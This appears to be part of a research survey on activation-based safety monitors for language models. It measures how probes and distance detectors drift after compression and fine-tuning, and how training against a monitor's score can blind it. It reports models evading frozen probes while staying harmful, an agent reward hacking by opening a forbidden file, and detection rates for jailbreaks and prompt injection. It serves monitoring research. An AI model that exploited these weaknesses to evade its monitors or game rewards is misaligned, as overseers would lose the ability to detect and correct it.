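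Min and colleagues also tested their detector on jailbreaks and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model is processing. It flagged 92% to 100% of prompts based on a well-known role-playing template and every injected text instruction, both of which have a conspicuous form. It flagged similar harmful requests made without any disguise 27% of the time on Llama and 92% on the largest model. It caught malicious code hidden among questions about code, where such code stands out less, in only 43% of cases on Llama but in every case on the largest model.

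Keenan and colleagues say that researchers rely on planted backdoors because models that reason deceptively in natural settings are hard to obtain. With backdoors, researchers know for certain which inputs are bad, but the planted behaviour is designed to almost never appear in normal use. Two of the 56 backdoored models that Min and colleagues tested were exceptions. The Llama model had begun to show the planted behaviour on clean inputs too, and the researchers describe the Qwen case as the same failure. About 77% of attacks on each model succeeded against the detector. The table excludes both models. Including them raises the average share of successful attacks from 4.2% to 9.4% on Llama and from 1.3% to 6.8% on the larger Qwen model. The reward hacking that Goodfire found in at least half of its coding runs is closer to these excluded cases than to a well-hidden backdoor.

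## Routine model updates: how far monitors drift and how well repairs work

Researchers fitted and tested most of the detectors described so far on the same version of the model. After deployment, developers compress and fine-tune models but may not update the monitor. Most measurements of how this affects monitors concern linear probes, so their implications for distance detectors are largely inferences.

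Quantisation stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, in fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that reduces computing requirements by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small correction to them. QLoRA trains the same kind of correction on top of a quantised model. None of these updates is meant to change what a monitor reports. Training on a monitor's own score does target it, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can then fall while the behaviour persists.

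### Frozen probes after compression and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes and tested them after twelve kinds of model update. The four monitors were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model ought to refuse. Five of the updates were quantisation methods. Six used LoRA training for following instructions, safety, or removing personal information, with the adapter either kept separate or merged into the weights. The last used QLoRA training for safety. With six layers per model and five probes per layer, this gave 2,520 cases, excluding quantised versions of Gemma that were not publicly available.

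| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantised weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
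| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation did little harm, while fine-tuning often did a lot. According to Duan, this is because quantisation methods are designed to preserve a model's outputs, which also tends to limit changes in its activations, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint.

The privacy monitors degraded most often, with AUROC falling by at least 0.05 in 57.1% of cases. The figure was 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal. These rates include the quantised models, on which the monitors rarely degraded. Counting only the fine-tuned models, the rate for privacy monitors was at least 82%. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handled personal information. Duan also suggests that narrow details of this kind are represented in directions along which activations vary little, so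 fine-tuning easily shifts them.

The 2,520 cases provide less evidence than 2,520 independent cases would, because the five probes at each layer learned from overlapping samples and the separate and merged versions of LoRA failed in almost exactly the same cases. The cases also came from only two models. Bakker and Louizos later found that 4-bit quantisation lowered the AUROC of refusal probes by 0.036 on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model but by only 0.002 on the 7-billion-parameter version. Smaller models may therefore need more checking after compression.

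Most of Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt. In a smaller check, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 AUROC after updates, while those that read the prompt lost 0.030. This matters for monitors of an AI agent's behavior, which must track what the model does after it receives a request.

### The same ranking with a different threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even when a monitor becomes unusable. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order does not change, but many normal inputs may cross the threshold.

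Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how probes drift across 16 updates between published versions of models. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and left both unchanged after the update. In the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC hardly changed, from 0.917 to 0.911.

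They ran 18 tests, including repeats of two updates on a second dataset. In the nine tests that started from a base model, the false positive rate at least doubled eight times. In the other nine, mostly updates to models that already had instruction training, it at least doubled twice. In one case it fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had gone stale. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in how often the rate doubled.

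Most of the changes were largely a shift and stretch of the scores of benign prompts. Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then counted how many exceeded the threshold. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90.5% of 63 tests. A team can repair the monitor by running stored benign prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold from their scores. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests of the repair.

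Resetting the threshold does not restore any lost ability to detect harm. In the Mistral example, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

### Information that moved

When a monitor fails after an update, the embeddings may have lost the information it needs or may now encode it in a different direction. Duan tested this by training new probes on the updated models. Across 42 cases, the new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so a linear probe could still use most of the information.

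Training a new probe requires labelled examples. Duan also tried a repair that does not, called label-free realignment. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix $A$ that maps each new activation $h'$ as closely as possible to its old counterpart $h$. The frozen probe then scores

$$w^\top A h' + b$$

with its original direction $w$ and offset $b$. On a grid of 216 cases, 105 probes did not need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. For the privacy monitors, average AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. A random rotation, or a matrix fitted to mismatched pairs of activations, made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on matching the two spaces correctly.

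Duan counted a probe as repaired if realignment recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70, a lenient standard that the privacy monitors exceeded by a wide margin. Realignment also needs activations from both models for the same prompts, so a team has to keep either the old model or its saved activations and the prompts that produced them.

Realigning a probe can also leave its threshold wrong. Shire and Kim realigned probes in 27 settings, and the probes still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones. But the false positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 settings with a matrix fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 with a matrix restricted to rotations and reflections. A team that realigns a probe should therefore also reset its threshold.

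Some probes need no realignment even after a large change. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was a chat model, and the other was distilled, meaning it had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUROC on the main test changed by no more than 0.027. A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector $w$, so even large movements perpendicular to it have no effect.

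How far activations move depends on the training. Tsatsos compared activations for the same prompts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96 for the distilled models, and at least 0.9998 for the available versions of the same base models that had received only reinforcement learning.

### Measuring positions against anchors

Realignment needs a new matrix for every update. Relative representations try to avoid this by describing each activation in terms that stay comparable between models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and record the angle between a new activation and the activation of each anchor:

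$$r(x) = \big[\,s(h(x), h(a_1)),\; \dots,\; s(h(x), h(a_k))\,\big], \qquad s(u, v) = \arccos\left(\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}\right)$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the anchors, and $k$ is 300 or 600 in the main tests. The probe takes these $k$ angles as input instead of the original coordinates. In the main version, $h(x)$ joins the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector. Two models can then have different numbers of layers and dimensions and still produce lists of angles of the same length.

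In two dimensions, suppose the anchors lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an activation lies at $(\sqrt{3}, 1)$. Its angles to the anchors are 30° and 60°. If another model swaps the two axes, the activation and both anchors move together, so the angles stay the same. Rotation also preserves the angles, but uneven stretching changes them.

The method allowed probes to work on models they weren't trained on. Between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations are the same size, ordinary probes performed at chance on the trivia tasks, while probes on the angles transferred well. For recognising unsafe replies, probes trained and tested on the same model had an AUROC of 0.949 on one dataset and 0.875 on another, compared with 0.864 and 0.836 for probes transferred from a different model. Bakker and Louizos chose the source model by testing on other models for which they had labels, but they needed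 no labels from the new model.

After the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with LoRA or QLoRA to refuse harmful requests, ordinary probes lost between 0.048 and 0.081 of AUROC, while the main anchored probe lost at most 0.012. On the 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary probes lost 0.080 to 0.098, and the main anchored probe lost 0.033 to 0.042.

It is unclear whether the anchors caused the improvement. In these tests, the anchors kept their positions from the original model, and only the new inputs came from the updated model. If the axes swap while the anchors stay put, the angles in the example change from 30° and 60° to 60° and 30°, so the reason for expecting anchors to help no longer applies. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors with the updated model, the main probe usually did no better, and in two of the settings on the smaller model it lost nearly twice as much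 AUROC. The main probe also combined six layers, while each ordinary probe used one. A single-layer anchored probe did worse than the ordinary probes in most settings on the larger model, so combining layers may explain much of the improvement.

Probes sometimes failed when transferred between models. On one test of factual questions, no probe from another model did much better than chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on that model worked well. On mathematics problems, transferred probes predicted whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would reach the right answer with an AUROC of 0.524, compared with 0.787 for a probe trained on GPT-OSS. In both cases, the model contained the information, but in a form the transferred probes could not use. A team without labelled examples from the new model could not directly detect this failure. Transfer also reduced recall at a fixed false positive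 rate more than it reduced AUROC.

A monitor that uses anchors still depends on the model it monitors, because that model computes the position of every new input and, if the monitor came from another model, the positions of the anchors too. Anchors also cannot undo feature collapse, because inputs with almost the same activation have almost the same angles to every anchor.

### Stable activations and changing features

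After an update, a model's embeddings can look almost unchanged by cosine similarity even though the features extracted from them have changed substantially. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. The average cosine similarity was at least 0.96 at every layer and training stage measured. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder to represent the same activations as a few features from a large dictionary. After the model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity at a late layer was 0.960 for the raw activations but 0.557 for the features. After safety training, the figures were 0.980 and 0.707.

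A cosine similarity of 0.96 makes the change look smaller than it is. It corresponds to an angle of about 16°, so an activation that keeps its length has moved by 28% of that length. If all activations share a large common component, the activations for two unrelated inputs might have a similarity of 0.95, and fine-tuning would then have moved each activation almost as far as the distance between them. The autoencoder's features may instead make the change look larger than it is. Each feature switches off below a threshold, so a small movement can turn it on or off, and the autoencoder learned its dictionary from the original model.

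Other measures of overall similarity can mislead in the same way. Shire and Kim used centred kernel alignment, which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs and equals 1 for a perfect match. Between the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, it was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet a frozen probe's false positive rate more than tripled.

In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing features. Dictionaries from base models reconstructed chat models' activations about as well as the base models' own, but individual features became active on different inputs. Some features they traced from base to chat models came to respond to harmful instructions, and intervening on these features showed that they helped produce refusals. A monitor that tracks only whether activations stay in the same general region could miss such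 a change.

### What goes stale in a distance detector

A model update that hardly affects a probe can still break a Mahalanobis detector, because the detector adds up embedding shifts in every direction. Its mean, covariance matrix and threshold can all become outdated.

Shire and Kim provide the closest available measurement of how far the mean drifts. They fine-tuned the base version of Mistral-7B with LoRA on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, and on two datasets that teach models to avoid harm. The average benign activation moved 16 to 59 standard deviations, with each coordinate measured in units of its own spread. Nearly all of this movement was perpendicular to the probe's direction. After 25 training steps on Alpaca, the mean had moved 28.9 standard deviations, but the probe's false positive rate was only 1.6 times its target even at the worst layer.

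A frozen distance detector would probably have fared much worse. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, the same number as in Mistral-7B, a typical normal activation lies at distance 64 and the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is about 65.6. If the mean moves by 28.9 standard deviations, the typical distance becomes

$$\sqrt{4096 + 28.9^2} \approx 70.2$$

and the detector flags almost every normal input. Even the smallest shift that Shire and Kim measured, 16.1 standard deviations, would raise the typical distance to 66.0 and cause alarms on about two-thirds of normal inputs. This calculation treats the coordinates as independent. When they vary together, the effect is larger if the shift follows directions in which normal activations vary little, and smaller if it follows directions in which they vary a lot.

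Small errors in the covariance matrix can do similar damage. Suppose an update leaves the mean unchanged but increases the variance by 5% in every direction. The false positive rate of a probe with Gaussian scores would rise from 1% to about 1.2%. But the typical Mahalanobis distance would rise from 64 to about 65.6, and the detector would flag nearly half of all normal inputs. Even quantisation, which Duan found mostly harmless for probes, could cause problems for the detector if rounding errors add a little noise in every direction. Some other compression methods rotate the embedding space, but Duan did not test any of these.

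Resetting the threshold would stop these false alarms, as it does for a probe, but it would not fully repair the detector. Suppose the mean has moved by 28.9 standard deviations and an anomaly lies 20 standard deviations from the new mean, back towards the old one. The frozen detector still measures from the old mean, so it gives the anomaly a distance of about 64.6 and typical normal inputs a distance of 70.2. Any threshold high enough to let those inputs pass will also let the anomaly pass. Refitting the mean raises the anomaly's distance to about 67.1, which is above the original threshold of 65.6, so the detector flags it.

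A distance detector is easier to refit than a probe because it needs only normal examples. A team can run its reference texts through the updated model and compute a new mean, covariance and threshold, if it has kept the texts and not only their activations. As shown earlier, refitting the plain Mahalanobis distance undoes any reversible linear change. The success of Duan's linear maps suggests that much of the drift is of this kind, at least in the directions that probes use. A distance detector also depends on thousands of other directions, which those tests did not examine.

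Realignment is a less attractive repair here. Regression tends to pull predictions towards the average, so the mapped activations would vary less than the originals. If they kept 90% of the variance in every direction, the typical distance would fall from 64 to 60.7, and a frozen detector would be less likely to flag anomalies. A map fitted to normal prompts might also put unusual inputs in the wrong place.

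Direct tests of distance detectors in related settings changed the inputs rather than the network. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) compares two detectors of unusual events in surveillance video that use the same fixed features. When the test footage came from a different dataset, AUROC fell from 0.707 to 0.505 for the nearest-neighbour distance and from 0.704 to 0.497 for the Mahalanobis distance. The choice of distance formula made little difference once the reference set no longer matched the footage.

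*Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) warns that low-variance directions can dominate the Mahalanobis distance so much that a monitor raises alarms on everything. Stronger regularisation reduced the excess alarms for one speech detector, but alarm rates stayed high for versions trained on another dataset, apparently because the new recordings really were different. A model update that slightly shifts normal activations along low-variance directions could also cause excess alarms.

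Evidence on compression is also indirect. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) examines how well image-and-text models recognise unfamiliar inputs after quantisation. An 8-bit method that reduced accuracy by at most 2% widened the gap in average confidence between familiar and unfamiliar inputs from 1.29 to 1.53. Cruder quantisation made the two groups' scores overlap more. Because these results are for confidence scores, they do not show that distances would remain equally useful for detection.

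### Drift as a warning sign

If fine-tuning has made the model misbehave on ordinary requests, refitting the detector after each update will make it treat that misbehaviour as normal. Comparing the old and new activations before refitting could reveal the change, but it would have to separate dangerous drift from the drift that every fine-tuning run causes.

A general test for change is a poor way to tell whether a model update has damaged a monitor. Shire and Kim used a standard statistical test to check whether benign prompts' probe scores followed the same distribution before and after each update. It detected 96.6% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, but it also raised an alarm in nearly half of the cases in which the rate had changed less. A check that estimated the false positive rate from the scores' mean and standard deviation detected 91.8%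 of the larger changes and raised false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. Both checks test for damage to the monitor, not whether the model has become dangerous.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used drift to look for danger in the model itself. Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training, for example on bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics. To detect it, the researchers first found seven directions in the original model's embedding space that correspond to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Each direction $d_t$ is the difference between the model's average activations under instructions that express the trait and under instructions that contradict it, scaled to length one. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the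 model and computed

$$\Delta s_t = (\bar{h}_{\text{new}} - \bar{h}_{\text{original}})^\top d_t$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over those prompts. This gives seven numbers that describe how the model has moved. A separate statistical model, trained on earlier fine-tuning runs whose results were known, uses them to predict how often the model will give misaligned answers. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

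The researchers tested this on 468 versions of four language models, saved during training on three datasets that the monitor had not seen. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. At the same false positive rate, it missed 24.0% of the dangerous versions when the researchers replaced its seven numbers with the distance between the old and new average activations, and 43.9% when they used seven random directions. Distance alone therefore carried a good deal of information, but the direction of movement added much more.

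Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and trained other copies on harmless answers to the same questions. The harmless training produced almost no misalignment, but in two of the four models it moved the activations 65% and 72% as far along the seven directions as the dangerous training did. A distance threshold low enough to catch mild cases of dangerous training could therefore easily flag harmless training too. In this test, the monitor using all seven numbers missed 6.2% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

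This monitor still needs examples of the danger it is meant to detect. When the researchers left all the harmful-advice datasets and extreme sports out of its training data, it missed 68.0% of the dangerous versions. It also rarely gave advance warning. Across 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the model crossed the 6% line in four, at the same check in sixteen, and later in four. The monitor would mainly be useful for deciding when to run slower, more expensive tests of behaviour.

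The monitor can become less accurate when the training method changes. After full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights instead of adding a small correction, its AUROC was still above 0.92, but at the old threshold it missed more than a fifth of the dangerous versions. A monitor built from the smaller models missed every dangerous version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After the researchers recalibrated it on that model, it missed 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, because it measures change from the starting model. Recalibration did not make it reliable on those models.

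## Experiments that train a model on its monitor's score

Quantisation and ordinary fine-tuning damage monitors by accident, because nothing in the training objective refers to the monitor. Developers can also add the monitor's score to the objective, so that training lowers the score directly. Researchers have tested this with probes and similar supervised detectors, so any conclusion about distance-based detectors is an inference.

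### Why use the score in training

A model's text does not always reveal the behaviour that developers want to remove. For example, people who rate answers may reward a false one because it can look as convincing as a true one. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, consider a developer with a few expensive reviewers who can spot lies and many cheaper ones who cannot. The developer could train a detector on the expensive reviewers' judgements and use it to pick out suspicious answers for them to check, so that a small amount of careful labelling covers a large dataset.

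Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from Goodfire, give a more general reason for training on a monitor's score. A model that solves a task and a model that cheats on it can earn the same reward, in which case the reward doesn't favor the first. If a probe can tell the two apart, training on its score can favor the model that solves the task. The drawback is that this training also optimizes against the probe that developers use to check the model.

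### Two routes from the score to the weights

Suppose the model with weights $\theta$ writes a text $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$, and the monitor gives the activations for that text a score $z_\theta(y)$. Training tries to lower the average score. In simplified form, the gradient that Fel and colleagues derive has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[z_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,\underbrace{z_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)}_{\text{changes which texts are likely}} \;+\; \underbrace{\nabla_\theta z_\theta(y)}_{\text{changes the score of a given text}}\,\big]$$

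For example, suppose a model answers a harmful request with instructions half the time and a harmless reply the other half. The instructions score 4 and the harmless reply scores 0, so the average is 2. Training can halve the average by making the model give the instructions only a quarter of the time. It can also do so by moving the activations until the instructions score 2, without changing how often the model gives them.

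Developers who use the score only as a reward keep the first term and drop the second. They treat each score as a fixed number, much like a human rating, and training makes low-scoring texts more likely. If they instead pass the gradient through the score, they keep both terms, and the gradient also includes precise information about how to change the activations.

Each update that trains the model on a reward can change the activations the probe reads, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations. Developers can prevent this by running the text through a frozen copy of the original model to compute the score. The second term is then exactly zero, and a given text always gets the same score.

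The gradient would carry different information if the monitor were a distance detector. For a linear probe, it points along the probe's direction $w$ wherever the activation lies. For the squared Mahalanobis distance without regularisation, it is

$$\nabla_h D(h)^2 = 2\,\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the gradient is (0, 12) at the anomaly (0, 6) and (0.2, 0) at the normal point (10, 0). Stepping against it moves an unusual activation towards the normal region, fastest along the directions in which normal activations vary least. A penalty on a probe's score acts on only one direction, while a penalty on distance would discourage every kind of unfamiliarity. The distance penalty could therefore encourage feature collapse and make the detector worse at catching problems unrelated to the one that prompted the training. None of these studies tested for these effects.

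### Frozen probes and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests gradient-based training with a probe's score as the only signal for improving behaviour. In the harmfulness experiments, the researchers used a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed and a version of Mistral 7B that its developers never trained to refuse. They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset.

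At each training step, the model answered 16 prompts, half of them harmful, and the probe scored the activation at every token of the answers. The loss for a token was $\max(0,\, 1 + z)$, which is zero when the score $z$ is −1 or lower. A second term penalised changes in how the model handled ordinary instructions. The probe stayed frozen in some runs, while in others the researchers trained it further after every step, using the same labelled answers but the model's new activations.

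With frozen probes, the loss went to zero while the average harmfulness of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for both models. With updated probes, harmfulness fell much further. The table shows results on 40 harmful prompts that the researchers had not used in training or in choosing which version of each model to keep. The "set of 16" consists of sixteen probes that read non-linear features of the activation, and it raises an alarm if any one of them does.

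| Model | Before training | Frozen probe | Updated probe | Frozen set of 16 | Updated set of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

The frozen probe failed because the activations for harmful and harmless answers both shifted in the direction that lowered its score, until both groups lay on the side the probe treats as safe. The groups were still as easy to tell apart as before, but the probe's boundary no longer lay between them. The updated probes followed the activations, turning by up to about 90° during training, so the same shift did not evade them for long.

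A frozen distance detector might not detect such a shift. The original harmfulness probes had an AUROC of about 0.88, which corresponds to group averages about 1.7 standard deviations apart if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Harmful activations would need to move only about that far along the probe's direction to reach where harmless ones used to be. As the earlier example in 4,096 dimensions showed, even a much larger move along a single direction barely changes the Mahalanobis distance. The real shifts may have been larger and may have involved other directions, which would make them easier to detect. Refitting the detector to harmless activations from the trained model would remove any shift that harmful and harmless activations share.

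The same method improved honesty in Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The MASK benchmark tests whether a model under pressure contradicts a belief it states when asked directly. When asked to write a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and leaked documents, while a trained version objected that the fossil evidence is overwhelming. On 100 such prompts, the share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with an updated linear probe, 0.70 with the set of 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear ones. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following hardly changed.

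### Whether new probes still work

In models trained with updated probes, newly fitted linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. New probes worked about equally well on the models trained against frozen probes, so those models still contained information about harmfulness after the frozen probes had stopped detecting it.

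These tests used held-out examples from the dataset that supplied the labels, not text written by the trained models. They show that the activations still distinguish harmful from harmless text in general, but a deployed monitor has to score the trained model's own output, including any new form of misbehaviour that training has favoured. The dishonesty probes were also much weaker on MASK, with an AUROC of 0.73 on the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training.

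### What the models wrote instead

The probe's score penalises harmful content but does not specify what a good answer to a harmful request would be. The models trained with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful prompts. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Others produced programs with the harmful part missing, or text that looped or broke down into lists of numbers. This disrupted text made up a large share of the answers, especially from Mistral, so part of the fall in harmfulness came from a loss of coherence on harmful prompts. The honesty experiments did not have this side effect.

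The reduction in harmfulness was also fragile. After the researchers fine-tuned the trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness of the one trained with the updated set of 16 rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning left the standard Llama 3 8B, which has ordinary safety training, at 0.12. The researchers suggest that the later fine-tuning may have overwritten a small change to the weights, but did not test this. A team that trains on a probe's score would therefore have to check both the model's behaviour and the probe after every later update.

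A distance detector might help catch disrupted answers. A harmfulness probe can rate looping text as safe, while a detector fitted to normal answers would probably flag it as unusual. A simple filter for repeated phrases, like the one the researchers used to sort the answers, would also catch much of it.

### Countdown: removing the gradient from the penalty

Fel and colleagues compare the two routes in a task where cheating is easy. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B reads numbers from a file and has to combine them into a sum that reaches a target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target, and it forbids the agent to open a second file that contains the exact value. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates.

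The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward of each attempt whose highest token score was high compared with the other attempts in its group of 32. They computed the score in three ways: on the model in training with no gradient through the score, on the same model with the gradient, and on a separate frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B, which read the agent's text.

All three almost eliminated the cheating within about ten updates, and by the end the agent solved 96% to 98% of the problems without opening the file. Fel and colleagues call these solutions honest, but the target was always the lowest number in the range, and an agent that learned this shortcut could earn full reward without opening the file. The good behaviour carried over to a chess task that the models had not trained on, where the penalised models opened a similar forbidden file in at most 0.4% of games, compared with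 30% for the original model.

The effects on the monitor differed much more than the effects on behaviour. The researchers ran the original model's attempts through each trained model and measured the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on permitted and forbidden actions, where chance is 0.5). This accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates when the gradient passed through the score, but stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 when it didn't. New probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case. These figures are averages over three runs.

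A frozen distance detector might have done badly even where the old probe did well. The cosine similarity between the average activation before and after training ranged from 0.91 to 0.97 across the different kinds of training. If the average activation kept the same length, it moved by 24% to 42% of that length. Fel and colleagues do not express this movement in units of the activations' spread, so a false positive rate can't be calculated from it. But the calculations for ordinary fine-tuning showed that much smaller movements could make a Mahalanobis detector flag most normal inputs.

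### Harmfulness: scoring with a frozen copy

For their harmfulness experiments, Fel and colleagues used the same two models and training data as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, but turned the score into a reward. They ran each answer through a frozen copy of the original model and measured how far the copy's activations lay along the direction from the average harmless answer to the average harmful one. They then penalised each token for the harm in the text that followed it.

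The table compares this with the gradient method, using an updated linear probe. For each run, the researchers chose the least harmful version that kept 95% of the original scores on general tests and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts.

| Model | Training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| | Gradient through updated probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
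| | Reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | None | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| | Gradient through updated probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| | Reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

The reward reduced harmfulness further and kept the original probe working, but it also made the models refuse more safe requests. Freezing the scoring model did little to keep the probe working. When the researchers instead computed the same kind of reward on the model in training and updated the direction after each step, the original probe's AUROC was again 0.84 and 0.85. Over short runs, then, the important choice was whether the gradient passed through the activations.

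Another comparison better isolates the effect of the gradient. The researchers started with a penalty that affected the model only through the probabilities of the words it wrote, then added one whose gradient passed through the model's activations. Adding the second penalty cut the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each harmfulness result comes from a single run, but the effect appears in both models and also in the Countdown task.

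In runs where the researchers kept updating the training probe, the original probe soon played no part in training. After 50 updates, it still did about as badly as in runs where it supplied the penalty throughout. Setting one probe aside as an independent check would therefore give little protection if another probe for the same property supplies the gradient.

### Longer training

The differences between the routes grew as training continued. After 400 updates with the gradient on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, which is worse than chance, so the probe usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.70, but a team without labelled examples from the trained model would not know to do that. Newly fitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87, so the model probably changed how it represented harmfulness rather than losing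 the information.

With the frozen copy, the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral after 400 updates and 0.86 on Llama after 1,000. Harmfulness stayed at 0.01, but the answers to harmful prompts became long moralising speeches or strings of refusals, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of the safe prompts. Training could not alter the frozen copy's activations, so it kept pushing the models towards text that scored as harmless on the copy.

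Computing activations with a frozen copy of the original model could also protect a distance detector. The copy's embedding space wouldn't change during training, so the reference set, covariance and threshold would stay valid without refitting. However, the developer would have to run a second model on every text. The copy would also receive only what the trained model writes, so, like a separate guard, it would miss anything the trained model computes but doesn't write.

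### Would a distance detector notice longer activations?

Training with the gradient also made the activations longer. This may be partly because lengthening them is an easy way to reduce the loss. If a probe has no offset and a token already scores −0.5, doubling the length of its activation takes the score to −1, where the penalty ends.

The growth also exposed a loophole in the training set-up. Fel and colleagues excluded from the loss any token whose activation was more than twice the original model's median length. As the activations grew, more of them crossed this limit, so a low loss could mean that they had become too long to be penalized. But when the reward came from the frozen copy, the lengths on Llama stayed within 3% of the original.

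Nobody ran a distance detector on these models, but a calculation gives some idea of what it would do. Suppose normal activations have mean zero and follow a Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions. Multiplying an activation by $c$ then multiplies its Mahalanobis distance by $c$:

$$D(c\,h) = c\,D(h)$$

With the earlier typical distance of 64 and threshold of 65.6, a typical activation reaches the threshold when its length grows by 2.5%. Doubling its length raises the distance to 128. If the mean is not zero, growth raises the typical squared distance further. A frozen detector would therefore easily detect a large increase in length. It would also flag more than half of normal inputs after uniform growth of 3%, which is no greater than the change in Llama's lengths in the run that preserved the original probe. Real activations may vary more in length than assumed here, which would make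 the detector less sensitive to both changes.

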